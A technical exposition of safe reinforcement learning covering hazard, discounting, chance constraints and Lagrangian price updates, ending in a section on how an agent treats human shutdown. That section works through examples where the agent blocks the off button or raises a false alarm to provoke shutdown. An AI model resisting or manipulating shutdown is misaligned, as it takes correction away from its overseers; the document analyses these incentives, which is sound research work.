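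We can apply this to the residual version by reading the discount as a 1 percent chance that the job ends safely at each step. The formula then gives a penalty of about 20,400, which makes the agent hide. Any penalty above 4,060 is enough here, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that nothing smaller than the formula's penalty would work. In one of their own tests, a penalty that ignored D was sometimes sufficient.

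Because D and C are hard to measure, Nangue Tasse and colleagues' algorithm uses the range of the agent's value estimates as the penalty and updates it during training. On a small grid with lava, the learned penalty grew as the agent's moves became less reliable. In a harder task, a simulated robot had to reach a series of goals, and any collision ended the episode. There, the algorithm failed much less often than constrained policy optimisation and a multiplier method, though it earned less reward. The researchers acknowledge that treating every failure as maximally bad produces very risk-averse policies.

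A penalty can still work well with residual hazard if it reflects how bad it would be to lose the agent. If losing the agent is as bad as losing 1,000 steps of work, a penalty of 1,000 makes it guard, whereas an almost-sure constraint would be infeasible. If losing it is worse than losing 4,060 steps of work, hiding is a reasonable choice. The designer's estimate has to be roughly right when there is residual hazard, although overstating the loss doesn't affect the agent's behaviour when the hazard is avoidable.

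For some hazards, no penalty makes the agent choose guarding, the intermediate behaviour. Suppose guarding carries a hazard of more than 1 in 300, and hiding is still half as dangerous. Mixing work with hiding can then match the hazard of guarding and earn more reward, so as the penalty rises, the agent switches directly from working to hiding.

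## How discounting and horizon decide whether eventual death is allowed

Every limit on the risk of failure covers some period. "At most 1 percent risk" can refer to the next hundred steps, to the whole future, or to a discounted total in which later deaths count less. If some hazard always remains, this choice determines whether any policy can meet the limit and whether an agent that meets it will still die eventually.

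### When survival forever is possible

Let h(t) be the hazard at step t, and assume that every hazard is below 1. The probability of surviving n steps is the product

S(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))

Because 1 − h is never more than e^(−h),

S(n) ≤ exp( −[h(1) + h(2) + … + h(n)] )

If the hazards add up to infinity, the right-hand side falls to zero and death is certain. If they have a finite sum, then after some step the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. By the union bound, an agent that reaches that step has a better than even chance of surviving forever. The agent has a positive chance of reaching that step because it faces only finitely many hazards before then, each below 1. So the agent has a positive chance of surviving forever exactly when the hazards have a finite sum.

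Any constant hazard sums to infinity, and so do some shrinking ones. If the hazard is 0.01/t at step t, death is certain, although the chance of survival takes about 10³⁰ steps to fall to one half. If the hazard is 0.01/t², the sum is 0.016, and the agent survives forever with probability 0.984.

In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) calls a sequence of survival probabilities "survivable" if the chance of surviving forever is positive. He measures a sequence by its *years at risk*, the number of years at the first year's risk that would be as dangerous as the whole infinite future. If the logarithm of the yearly survival probability shrinks by 40 percent each year, the sequence has 2.5 years at risk. A first-year risk of 1 percent then gives a 97.5 percent chance of surviving forever.

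To last indefinitely, an agent needs its hazard to keep falling. As well as independent copies, Eubanks considers a single agent that lowers its hazard by getting better at predicting danger. In his survival game, the agent either engages with its environment or sits out each turn, and it dies if it engages on a bad one. Suppose odd turns are safe except for odd multiples of 999. An agent that has learned only that odd turns are safe dies on turn 999. To avoid this, it has to keep finding more general rules before it meets a fatal exception. Sitting out carries no risk in this game, so the agent can observe for as long as it needs. In the residual-hazard version of the three-action example, even hiding has a hazard of 0.00005, so no amount of learning makes the sum of the hazards over time finite.

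When the agent can only be in finitely many states, it can survive forever only if there is a group of states in which it is completely safe. If the viability kernel is empty, the deletion algorithm removes every living state within some number of rounds N. From every living state, the agent then has at least some fixed probability of dying within N steps, whatever it does. This risk recurs every N steps, so the agent is certain to die eventually.

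Similar results hold for continuous states. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) considers safety over an unlimited future. If the safe set contains a region that the system never leaves, the probability of staying safe is the probability of reaching that region without failing first. Otherwise, it is zero. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) gives a corresponding condition for systems whose controller chooses actions.

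Without such a region, the robot near the cliff can survive forever only because it has unlimited room to move away. If we put a wall 20 metres from the edge, the robot will eventually fall.

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, use this condition to certify safety. They consider a closed and bounded safe set, continuous equations of motion and random disturbances from a known, bounded range. They prove that the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from at least one starting state if and only if the safe set contains a *robust invariant set*, which is a set the system cannot leave under any disturbance in that range.

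Whether a set is robustly invariant depends on which disturbances are possible, and their probabilities don't matter. Wu and colleagues can therefore compute such a set from the equations of motion and the range of disturbances. They then use a finite sample of disturbances to certify, at a chosen confidence level, that the system is likely enough to reach the set within a fixed number of steps without failing first. Once the system is in the set, it needs no further statistical guarantee. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) had found no computational method in the literature for finding regions of this kind in continuous systems.

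### What a 1 percent limit permits

In the residual version, an agent that always guards has a constant hazard of 0.0001, so it is certain to die eventually. Whether it meets a 1 percent limit depends on how we read the limit.

| Reading of "at most 1 percent risk" | Risk of always guarding | Limit met? |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted by 0.99 per step | 0.0098 | Yes |
| Within 100 steps | 0.00995 | Yes |
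| Within 10,000 steps | 0.63 | No |
| At any time | 1 | No, and no other policy meets it |
| In each window of 100 steps, given survival so far | 0.00995 per window | Yes, in every window |

A small change to the period can change whether a policy is allowed. Always guarding breaks the limit if the period is 101 steps. From 202 steps, always hiding breaks it too, so no policy qualifies. With discounting, always guarding breaks the limit once γ exceeds about 0.9902, and always hiding does once γ exceeds about 0.9951. Designers often choose γ to suit the task reward, but raising it here from 0.99 to 0.996 to make the agent plan further ahead would also make its survival constraint infeasible.

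The discounted limit, like Lu and Yi's, permits certain death if it comes late enough. Here an agent could stay safe until step 459 and then destroy itself, at a discounted cost of 0.0099.

### Discounting as a random stopping time

Suppose a job has a probability of 1 − γ of ending after each step, whatever the agent does, and let T be its last step. The job reaches step t with probability

P(T ≥ t) = γᵗ

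We multiply the cost of a death at step t by this same factor, so the discounted death cost is the probability that the agent dies before a randomly timed job ends.

At γ = 0.99, such a job lasts 100 steps on average. Half the jobs end before step 69, and only about 1 in 23,000 reaches step 1,000. The cost of 0.0098 for always guarding is the probability of dying during one of these jobs.

Wagener and colleagues express the same equivalence as an average over horizons. Let q(n) be the probability that the agent has died by step n. Their chance constraint is

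(1 − γ) Σ γⁿ q(n) ≤ δ

where the sum runs over all horizons n. The weight (1 − γ)γⁿ is the probability that the random job ends exactly at step n.

To convert this into a discounted cost, let a(t) be the probability of dying at step t. The agent can die only once, so q(n) is the sum of a(t) over all steps up to n. Each a(t) therefore contributes to every horizon from t onwards, and the weights of those horizons add up to γᵗ. Changing the order of summation gives

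(1 − γ) Σ γⁿ q(n) = Σ γᵗ a(t)

The right-hand side is the discounted cost of death, counted once, when the agent enters the fatal state. At γ = 0.99, horizons shorter than 100 steps have 63 percent of the total weight.

Wagener and colleagues consider this average natural in a discounted problem because the expected reward has the same form. It is also the right measure of risk if the job ends at random, as when a rover's mission has the same chance of losing its funding every day. But a designer may use discounting only to keep the total reward finite. The agent then doesn't stop at a random time and may still be running at step 1,000, where the constraint has almost no effect.

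A designer can avoid this by discounting the reward and not the risk, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do, but then no cap below 1 is feasible in the residual version.

### How long a discounted guarantee lasts

A discounted budget d does give some protection over a limited period. Every death up to step N costs at least γᴺ, so

P(death by step N) ≤ d / γᴺ

With d = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the risk of death within 100 steps is at most 2.7 percent. By step 459 the bound exceeds 100 percent, so it no longer limits the risk.

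Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, first choose the period they want to protect, then tighten the constraint to suit it. They enforce a joint chance constraint over that period by limiting the sum of the probabilities of being unsafe at each step. The resulting problem has almost no duality gap, which helps methods that use Lagrange multipliers.

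Their first theorem covers an episode that runs from step 0 to step T. The tightened constraint is

Σ P(s(t) ∈ F) ≤ δ

where the sum runs over the whole episode. By the union bound, any policy that meets it is safe for the entire episode with probability at least 1 − δ. Paternain and colleagues show that such a policy exists if some policy is safe throughout with probability at least 1 − δ/(T + 1).

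Their second theorem covers a discounted task with no end. The designer chooses a time T₀ and requires

Σ γᵗ P(s(t) ∈ F) ≤ γ^T₀ × δ

where the sum now runs over the whole future. Every step up to T₀ has a weight of at least γ^T₀. Dividing by that weight shows that the probabilities of being unsafe up to T₀ add up to at most δ, so the agent is safe until then with probability at least 1 − δ. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee stops at T₀, though the designer can set T₀ as late as desired if safe enough policies exist.

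To ensure that some policy meets this second constraint, the theorem assumes one that is safe forever with probability at least

1 − γ^T₀ × (1 − γ) × δ

For γ = 0.99, T₀ = 100 and δ = 0.01, the permitted risk is 0.366 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.000037. A designer who wants 99 percent safety for 100 steps must therefore already have a policy that is safe forever with probability 0.999963. For 1,000 steps, the permitted risk drops to about 4 in a billion.

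No policy in the residual version meets this condition, because none has any chance of surviving forever. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, yet the tightened constraint is infeasible there too. Its limit is 0.0037, but always hiding gives a total of 0.49 because the sum counts every step the agent spends dead. The first theorem's constraint has the same problem. Over 100 steps, its limit is 0.01 and always hiding gives about 0.25, even though always guarding keeps the true risk of death below 1 percent.

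Yet in the avoidable-hazard version, where guarding is completely safe, the second constraint allows an agent to guard for 1,016 steps and then destroy itself. The discounted steps it spends dead from step 1,017 add up to just under 0.0037.

### Renewing the budget

A designer can also limit the risk of death in each window of time, here to 1 percent, and reset the limit when the window ends. If the agent takes the full 1 percent risk every time, its chance of surviving n windows is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below one half after 69 windows and below 1 percent after 459. With windows of 100 steps, the agent is more likely dead than alive after 6,900 steps, even though it stayed within the limit in every window.

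Replanning at every step can be far more dangerous. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, study agents that cannot observe their state directly and so plan from a probability distribution over possible states. Their constraint limits the risk over the next L steps, given the agent's current beliefs. It doesn't count risks the agent has already survived, so each new plan starts with a full risk budget.

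In the avoidable version, an agent that replans in this way with a 1 percent limit over the next 100 steps works at every step, as it does under a renewed expected-cost budget. Its chance of survival falls below one half after 69 steps instead of 69 windows.

*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* notes that the horizon in a safety guarantee can be the short period over which a controller predicts or the long period of a whole motion plan. A guarantee of 99 percent safety over 100 steps protects an agent much less if those steps are only the controller's prediction window than if they cover the whole plan.

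The budget could instead shrink with each window so that the total stays finite. If it starts at 1 percent and halves each time, the total risk is at most 2 percent. In the avoidable version, the agent can comply forever by guarding. In the residual version, with windows of 100 steps, it can guard through the first window but must hide through the second. No policy satisfies the third window's budget of 0.25 percent, because even hiding has a risk of 0.5 percent per window.

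### Why discounting cannot hide a risk from a limit of zero

Discounting makes no difference if the limit is exactly zero. The undiscounted risk of death is Σ a(t), and the discounted risk is Σ γᵗ a(t). Because no a(t) is negative and every γᵗ is positive, each sum is zero exactly when every a(t) is zero. Ganai and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any non-negative safety cost and use it to justify a discounted constraint with a limit of zero.

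An almost-sure constraint therefore permits the same policies at γ = 0.5 as at γ = 0.999. A viability kernel doesn't depend on γ either, since it contains the states from which some policy has zero risk. The equivalence fails at any positive limit, however small, because a certain death is discounted below the limit if it happens late enough. Ganai and colleagues point out that designers usually set the limit in a constrained Markov decision process above zero.

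The proof requires that no term be negative. The discounted safety value from the discussion of viability kernels, which classified a doomed agent as safe, doesn't meet this condition because it combines negative values for living states with a positive value for death. Enough steps of life can therefore outweigh a certain death.

The error in a neural network's estimate can also hide a very small discounted risk, as with Li and colleagues' safety values. Castellano and colleagues' barrier function avoids this because a value of −∞ does not shrink as it spreads backwards through time.

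The equivalence does not extend to a time limit, which gives later deaths no weight at all.

### Choosing between a time limit and an unlimited future

Without a time limit, a constraint on the risk of death may not distinguish between policies. In the residual version, for example, working and guarding have the same risk of eventual death but very different risks over 1,000 steps. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022), which considers a bounded set of states with random noise, uses a finite horizon for this reason. If the noise has no upper bound, the probability of eventually entering an unsafe region is "trivially 1".

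The result for an unlimited future can also depend on assumptions that are very hard to test. One example is the battery pack whose distance from its ideal temperature halves at every step, now with random heating or cooling that has a standard deviation of 1 degree. A difference of 20 degrees still destroys the pack. If the disturbances follow a normal distribution, an extreme one will eventually destroy it, but on average this takes more than 10⁶⁰ steps. If the designer instead assumes that no disturbance exceeds 6 degrees, the designer will conclude that a pack that starts within 12 degrees of its ideal temperature stays within that range forever.

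Disturbances larger than 6 degrees have a probability of about 2 in a billion per step under the normal distribution, so the two models are almost indistinguishable in practice. Over all time, one predicts certain failure and the other certain survival, but over 10,000 steps both give a negligible risk. For this battery, a limit over its service life is much more informative than a limit over all time.

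The case against a time limit is that the agent may still be running when the limit expires. Wu and colleagues argue that many systems need protection for as long as they operate, and that existing guarantees for a fixed horizon do not automatically extend to an infinite one. In the version where death is avoidable, an agent whose risk is limited only for the first 100 steps will work after that until it dies, although guarding would have kept it alive forever.

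The agent can also make its later death unavoidable by what it does before the deadline. If the corridor robot must survive only its next three steps, it may walk to the third cell and strand itself there. The designer can prevent this by requiring the robot to be on its charger after the third step. Wu and colleagues' method similarly combines a finite journey with a destination that is safe forever.

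When no such destination exists, a designer can set the time limit to the longest anyone expects to need the agent, and also limit the hazard the agent would face at the end if it survived. Without the second limit, the agent could save effort by skipping maintenance and reach the deadline alive but about to fail.

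## When the price of survival grows without limit

A designer who fixes a penalty for death in advance has to guess how large it should be. A primal-dual method instead adjusts the penalty during training. It starts with a low penalty, raises it while the agent's risk exceeds a set limit, and lowers it when the agent is safer than required. If no policy can meet the limit, the penalty grows without bound. The agent may then give up its task to survive a little longer, or it may behave as if death carried no penalty.

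### How the price is set

Let V(π) be the expected discounted reward of a policy π, C(π) its discounted death cost and d the budget. The *Lagrangian* combines them into one number:

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, maximising L is the same as maximising reward with a fixed penalty of λ for dying. *Dual ascent* repeats two steps. It finds the policy with the highest L at the current λ, then updates λ with a step size α:

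λ ← max{ 0, λ + α (C(π) − d) }

A policy that exceeds the budget by 0.1 therefore raises λ by 0.1α. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ a learned price of constraint violation.

At the best solution, either λ is zero or the policy uses its whole budget. This property is called complementary slackness, and *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) includes it among its supporting results. In the three-action example, a budget above 0.4975 permits every policy, so λ is zero.

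Let D(λ) be the highest L that any policy achieves at a given λ. A policy within the budget has C − d ≤ 0, so its L is at least as large as its reward. D(λ) is therefore at least V*, the value of the best permitted policy. Dual ascent adjusts λ to minimize D(λ), and any difference between that minimum and V* is the *duality gap*.

Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero if rewards are bounded and *Slater's condition* holds. This condition requires some policy π₀ to satisfy the constraint with room to spare, so that

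C(π₀) ≤ d − m for some m > 0

*Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), which studies several agents under shared constraints, describes the condition as standard for primal-dual methods.

Slater's condition also limits the price. With a zero gap, V* equals D(λ*) at the best multiplier λ*. D(λ*) is at least the Lagrangian of π₀, which is at least V(π₀) + λ*m. Rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (V* − V(π₀)) / m

The bound loosens as the margin m shrinks. Under an almost-sure constraint the budget is zero, and no policy can have fewer than zero deaths, so the margin is always zero and this argument gives no bound. A finite λ may still be enough. In the avoidable-hazard version, any λ above 60.8 makes the agent guard, and dual ascent then leaves λ unchanged.

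Paternain and colleagues' zero-gap result covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent them only approximately. If its error is at most ε, they prove that the resulting loss is at most

(B + λ′) × ε / (1 − γ)

where B is a bound on the reward and λ′ is the best multiplier for a slightly tighter constraint. A constraint with a high price therefore needs a more accurate network to give the same guarantee.

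### Three budgets in the residual-hazard version

As with a fixed penalty, the agent works if λ is below 62.4, guards if λ is between 62.4 and about 4,060, and hides if λ is higher. The table shows the results for three budgets when λ starts at zero, α is 1 and the agent finds the exact best policy in every round.

| Budget d | Price needed | Best permitted policy | Value | Updates to reach the price |
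|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 62.4 | Guard, but work in 1 step in 4,900 | 19.82 | About 130 |
| 0.005 | About 4,060 | Hide, but guard in 1.5 percent of steps | 0.30 | About 830,000 |
| 0.004 | No price is enough | None | None | Never |

With a budget of 0.01, the agent works at first and exceeds the budget by 0.4875, so the price rises quickly. Once the price passes 62.4, the agent guards instead, which leaves only 0.0002 of the budget unused, so the price falls very slowly. When it drops below 62.4, the agent works for one update and the price jumps again. In the long run, the agent works about once every 2,475 updates.

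The best permitted policy mixes working and guarding, but dual ascent only finds policies that do one or the other. The average over all updates meets the budget, but a designer who stops training at the wrong moment gets a policy under which the agent works until it dies.

With a budget of 0.005, hiding is the only one of the three actions that stays within the limit, by 0.000074. The agent does not hide until the price reaches 4,060. Before that, it guards for hundreds of thousands of updates, exceeding the budget by 0.0048 each time.

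With a budget of 0.004, even hiding exceeds the limit by 0.0009. The agent starts hiding after about 690,000 updates, and the multiplier λ then keeps rising without changing the agent's behaviour. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) states the general rule that a constraint is infeasible if the dual problem has no finite best value. A long rise in λ is weaker evidence of infeasibility, because λ also rises for a long time with a budget of 0.005, which the agent can meet.

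### A price that changes nothing

Now suppose the designer discounts the reward but not the death cost. In the residual-hazard version, C(π) is then 1 for every policy, so

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ (1 − d)

The penalty is the same whatever the agent does. With d = 0.01 and α = 1, λ rises by 0.99 at every update and reaches 990,000 after a million, but the agent still works at every step, as it would with no constraint. A large multiplier on its own therefore doesn't show that an agent is cautious, although with the discounted cost, an impossible budget did eventually make the agent hide.

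Training runs usually stop after a set number of steps, which changes the result again. Over 1,000 steps, there is still no policy that can meet a limit of 0.01, but the policies now differ in risk, so the rising price makes the agent hide. A time limit the programmer chose for convenience can therefore determine whether the agent takes the greatest risk available or the smallest.

Many algorithms also rescale the Lagrangian so that a large λ does not cause huge policy changes. *CSPO* (2026) describes one such method, which divides the objective by 1 + λ, giving the reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 4,060, the reward's weight is only 0.00025. In the undiscounted case, this weight shrinks towards zero while the cost gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy to another, so learning slows down or follows random errors in the cost estimates.

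### When the limit is feasible but training goes wrong

A multiplier can also cause problems when the limit is achievable. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that λ is a running total of past violations, which control engineers call integral control. It responds slowly when the policy changes. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which the penalty is first too small to prevent violations and then so large that the policy becomes overcautious.

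Suppose the budget is 0.01 and the cost estimates arrive 20 updates late. When λ drops below 62.4, the agent works for about 20 updates before λ responds. λ then overshoots by about 10, because the late estimates still show the agent working after it has gone back to guarding. At 0.0002 per update, λ takes about 50,000 updates to come down again. Starting with a high λ avoids the initial period of danger, but *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* warns that it can slow learning.

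Some methods use a neural network to set a separate price for each state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues identify two ways this makes the oscillations worse. The network may put high prices on safe states because they resemble dangerous ones nearby. As the policy changes and the training data shifts, it may also stop assigning a high price to a dangerous state, such as the edge of a cliff that a robot had learned to avoid.

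Rare deaths also make the estimates unreliable. Suppose the algorithm updates λ after each batch of 100 simulated jobs, and each job has a 1 percent chance of ending at every step. An agent that always hides has a 0.0049 probability of dying during a job, so 61 percent of batches contain no deaths. If the budget is 0.004, which is impossible to meet, λ falls after most updates, although it rises in the long run.

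*Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) considers a constraint that requires zero expected violation at the end of a run. It notes that in an earlier algorithm, a long series of batches without violations drives the multiplier λ towards zero even though the agent still needs it. It proposes a floor below which λ cannot fall. If the floor is higher than the multiplier the problem requires, every optimal policy satisfies the constraint. With a budget of zero, a floor of 61 would be enough to keep the agent guarding in the avoidable-hazard version, but no floor can make zero risk achievable in the residual-hazard version.

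The simplest way to check whether a limit is achievable is to ignore the reward and train the agent only to minimise its death cost, as Chow and colleagues suggest for finding a baseline. But a designer who has to estimate the cost by simulation would need more than two million jobs in the residual-hazard version to show with 95 percent confidence that hiding meets a budget of 0.005.

### Keeping the price under control

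The most direct remedy is to cap λ. With a budget of 0.004, the agent works under a cap of 50, guards under a cap of 1,000 and hides under a cap of 5,000. The cap then acts as a fixed penalty, so the designer again has to decide how bad the agent's death would be. A cap can also prevent the agent from meeting an achievable limit. With a budget of 0.005 and a cap of 1,000, the agent guards, which puts it at almost twice the limit.

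Some algorithms go straight to the best λ between zero and the cap instead of moving in small steps. Because L is linear in λ, the best choice is the cap when the agent is over budget and zero when it is under. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) call this a bang-bang response in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They replace it with a search that can settle on intermediate values, and report that average cost was within budget in all six test settings.

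A designer can also allow the agent to exceed the budget by an explicit slack s and charge M for each unit of it:

maximise V(π) − M s subject to C(π) ≤ d + s and s ≥ 0

The multiplier then never needs to exceed M, so the result is the same as with a cap, except that the designer can see how far the agent missed the target. With d = 0.004 and M = 1,000, the agent guards and s is 0.0058.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reduces oscillation by adding two terms to the running total. One responds to the current violation and the other to how fast it is changing, so the penalty can rise before the total has built up. The paper reports better safety and performance on a standard set of simulated robot tasks.

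Later results are mixed. Zhang, Yang and colleagues say that PID control often does no better than the ordinary update. Sootla and colleagues also found no significant difference, even after considerable tuning. In their car robot task, PID control lowered the average cost from 16.65 to 13.72 but raised the cost that 99 percent of runs stayed below from 64 to 83. If high costs mean serious damage, PID control made the worst runs more dangerous even though it improved the average.

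Zhang, Zhang and colleagues instead use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates the effect of noise and policy changes on the cost and adjusts λ to compensate. They compared it with the ordinary and PID updates on simulated driving tasks, using several learning algorithms. The table shows how often the agent violated its constraint during training.

| Algorithm and task | Ordinary update | PID | ADRC |
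|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, pushing an object | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, reaching a goal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, pushing an object | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, reaching a goal | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG, reaching a goal | 71% | 72% | 68% |

ADRC did best in every row, though the margin was small for DDPG. On a separate swimming task, fully trained ADRC policies still violated the constraint 12 to 14 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 38 percent for PID. These gains are useful when a violation means a knock or a few seconds of speeding, but if violations were fatal, an agent would rarely survive training.

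Part of the improvement comes from a budget that starts loose and tightens. If the agent's cost is initially C₀ and not changing, the budget at time t is

r(t) = d + (C₀ − d)(1 + kt) e^(−kt)

where k sets the speed. This avoids a sudden rise in λ at the start, when the policy is far from safe. Without the loose start, violations in one test rose from 33 to 65 percent of training. But if the cost is death and the first policy always works, the initial budget is 0.4975, which permits the agent to go on working.

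Zhang, Yang and colleagues stabilise training by adding a penalty proportional to the square of the violation. For a single constraint that the agent currently exceeds, the objective becomes

V − λ (C − d) − (ρ/2)(C − d)²

where ρ is a constant. The effective price of further risk is λ + ρ(C − d), and the method uses this as the next λ. Suppose that d = 0.01, ρ = 1,000 and λ starts at zero. The best policy mixes working and guarding so that the effective price is exactly 62.4, which puts C at 0.072. The next λ is then 62.4, and one update has done the work of 130. The following policy is a mixture that meets the budget exactly, so the agent no longer switches between extremes.

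They report that in simulation their method was safer and earned more reward than existing methods. But their proof that the multipliers converge depends on standard assumptions, and none of these techniques can meet an impossible limit. For example, with a budget of 0.004, the squared penalty only makes λ rise faster.

Having several constraints, each with its own multiplier, creates another problem. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (2026) points out that satisfying one constraint by a wide margin can offset a violation of another in the Lagrangian. For instance, a robot that saves a lot of energy could score well despite taking too great a risk of destruction. The paper proves that the multipliers nevertheless stay bounded in its setting, where an algorithm allocates resources as requests arrive.

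### Survival before any reward

If λ is infinite, the agent ranks policies first by their risk of death and uses reward only to break exact ties. This ordering is called *lexicographic* because a dictionary orders words by their first letter, and by their second only when the first letters match.

In a particular finite problem, a large enough finite price may give the same result. In the residual-hazard version, any λ above 4,060 does. But no finite price works in every problem. If hiding lowered the hazard by only one in a trillion compared with guarding, the price would have to be about 200 billion before the agent would hide.

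*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) derives such an ordering from an axiom called Safety First. Under this axiom, a gamble with any chance of the worst outcome, however small, is worse than every gamble with no chance of it, whatever the rewards.

This conflicts with *continuity*, one of the four axioms of standard expected utility theory. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be a reward of 2, B a reward of 1 and C death. Under Safety First, any mixture with some chance of death is worse than B, and a mixture with no chance of death is just A, which is better than B. No mixture is equally good, so a single number can't represent these preferences.

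The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity, the other three axioms lead to a list of numbers compared in order. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that with one infinitely bad outcome, two numbers are enough: the probability of avoiding that outcome, and the expected reward, which matters only when the probabilities are equal. In their example, an agent faces a 0.1 chance of disaster whenever it leaves certain cells. It gives up a large reward to take a safer route, but when two routes are equally safe, it takes the one with more reward.

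They favour strict priority partly because they think some safety requirements should not be traded off. They also show that it preserves useful properties of ordinary decision processes. If each of the numbers is discounted by a factor below 1, a single policy that makes no random choices is optimal from every starting state. Under an expected-cost budget, by contrast, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts.

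In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues defend an absolute prohibition on practical grounds, arguing that a guarantee of no failures under stated conditions gives engineers something clear to audit. They describe their approach as the extreme case of a constrained decision process, where the failure budget is zero or the penalty for failure is infinite.

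Their method uses a filter to replace any action that would take the agent out of the viability kernel. They prove that learning with a perfect filter does no worse in the long run than the best policy that never fails. In simulated tests, their agents had no violations during training and matched or exceeded the final performance of unfiltered agents.

The proof assumes that the kernel is not empty. In the residual-hazard version it is empty, and giving survival strict priority makes the agent hide if the designer discounts the penalty for death or sets a time limit. Without either, all policies have the same probability of eventual death. Shakerinava and colleagues' formula counts reward only from runs that avoid the worst outcome. If we extend it to an unlimited future, no runs avoid that outcome, so every policy scores the same. The ordering was meant to put survival first, but it would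 then rank an agent that works until it dies no lower than one that hides.

A more general objection is that exact ties are rare. Two routes across a building almost never have the same risk, so the agent would choose between them based on tiny differences in safety, or on errors in its estimates, and reward would rarely matter. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priority suits only objectives that cannot be traded against each other, and that these may be uncommon in practice.

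A designer can soften the rule by treating small differences in risk as ties. Shakerinava and colleagues cite a 2015 algorithm by Wray and colleagues that allows some slack in each objective. If the agent may exceed the lowest achievable death cost by 0.005, it can guard in the residual-hazard version, and its value is 19.81 instead of zero. The limit is always feasible because it is set relative to what the agent can achieve. But in the avoidable-hazard version, where the lowest death cost is zero, the agent would use the same slack to work occasionally, taking a risk it could have avoided.

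Another option is to give survival priority only above a stated level of risk. The agent then ranks policies by

max{ 0, C(π) − d }

and uses reward to choose among those with the lowest result. If the budget is achievable, this gives the ordinary constrained solution. If it is not, the agent minimises its death cost, so with d = 0.004 it hides, and no multiplier has to rise forever.

The threshold can make the agent's preferences inconsistent. Suppose the limit is 1 percent, option A has a risk of exactly 1 percent and a high reward, and option B has no risk and a lower reward. The agent prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets its chosen option or a third one with a risk of 2 percent. Choosing A now gives an overall risk of 1.5 percent, which exceeds the limit, and choosing B gives exactly 1 percent. The agent therefore switches to B, although the coin toss adds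 the same third option to both choices. An agent that gave survival strict priority would choose B in both cases, and an agent with a fixed finite penalty would also choose the same option both times, whether A or B.

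## Human-initiated shutdown: forbidden state or permitted ending

Most models use an absorbing state both for a machine that has been destroyed and for one that its operators have switched off, because neither machine takes any more actions or earns any more reward. But operators need to be able to switch a machine off, and an agent that treats this as its own death has a reason to stop them. The designer therefore has to decide how the constraint should treat the off state, whether or not a stored program has really ended.

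### One process with four labels

We can compare the options by adding an off state to the three-action example. It is absorbing and gives a reward of 0. At the end of each step, humans press the off button with probability 0.02. The agent has three new actions, each of which takes a step and earns nothing:

- Blocking stops humans from ever pressing the button, starting with the current step, and has the same hazard as guarding.
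- Pressing switches the agent off by its own hand.
- Provoking makes humans press the button at once, for instance by raising a false alarm.

Pressing and provoking carry no risk of death. The table shows what the agent does under each label if its probability of entering a fatal state must be exactly zero.

| Label for the off state | Avoidable hazard | Residual hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Block, then guard | No permitted policy |
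| Permitted at no cost | Block, then guard | Switch off at once |
| Exempt only when humans press | Block, then guard | Provoke humans at once |
| Sought, with a reward of 1,000 | Switch off at once | Switch off at once |

In the avoidable-hazard version, the agent blocks the button under three of the four labels, including the two that allow humans to press it. The labels change the constraint but not the reward. An agent that guards has a value of 6.7 if it leaves the button alone, because humans will probably switch it off fairly soon, and 19.8 if it blocks the button first. With no constraint, blocking raises the value of always working from 25.3 to 49.7.

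### When the off state is forbidden

Each step with the button working carries a 2 percent risk of shutdown, so if the agent leaves the button alone, the probability that humans switch it off within 100 steps is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87. A 1 percent limit on entering the off state requires the agent to block the button almost immediately, because it can delay by one step at most half the time. If the agent had no way to block the button, no policy could satisfy the constraint.

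Loosening the limit doesn't help if death and shutdown both count toward it. Suppose the designer allows a combined risk of 87 percent over 100 steps, to leave room for humans to press the shutdown button. The agent still blocks the button, because it earns more that way, and then works at every step. Its risk of death is 63 percent, well within the limit.

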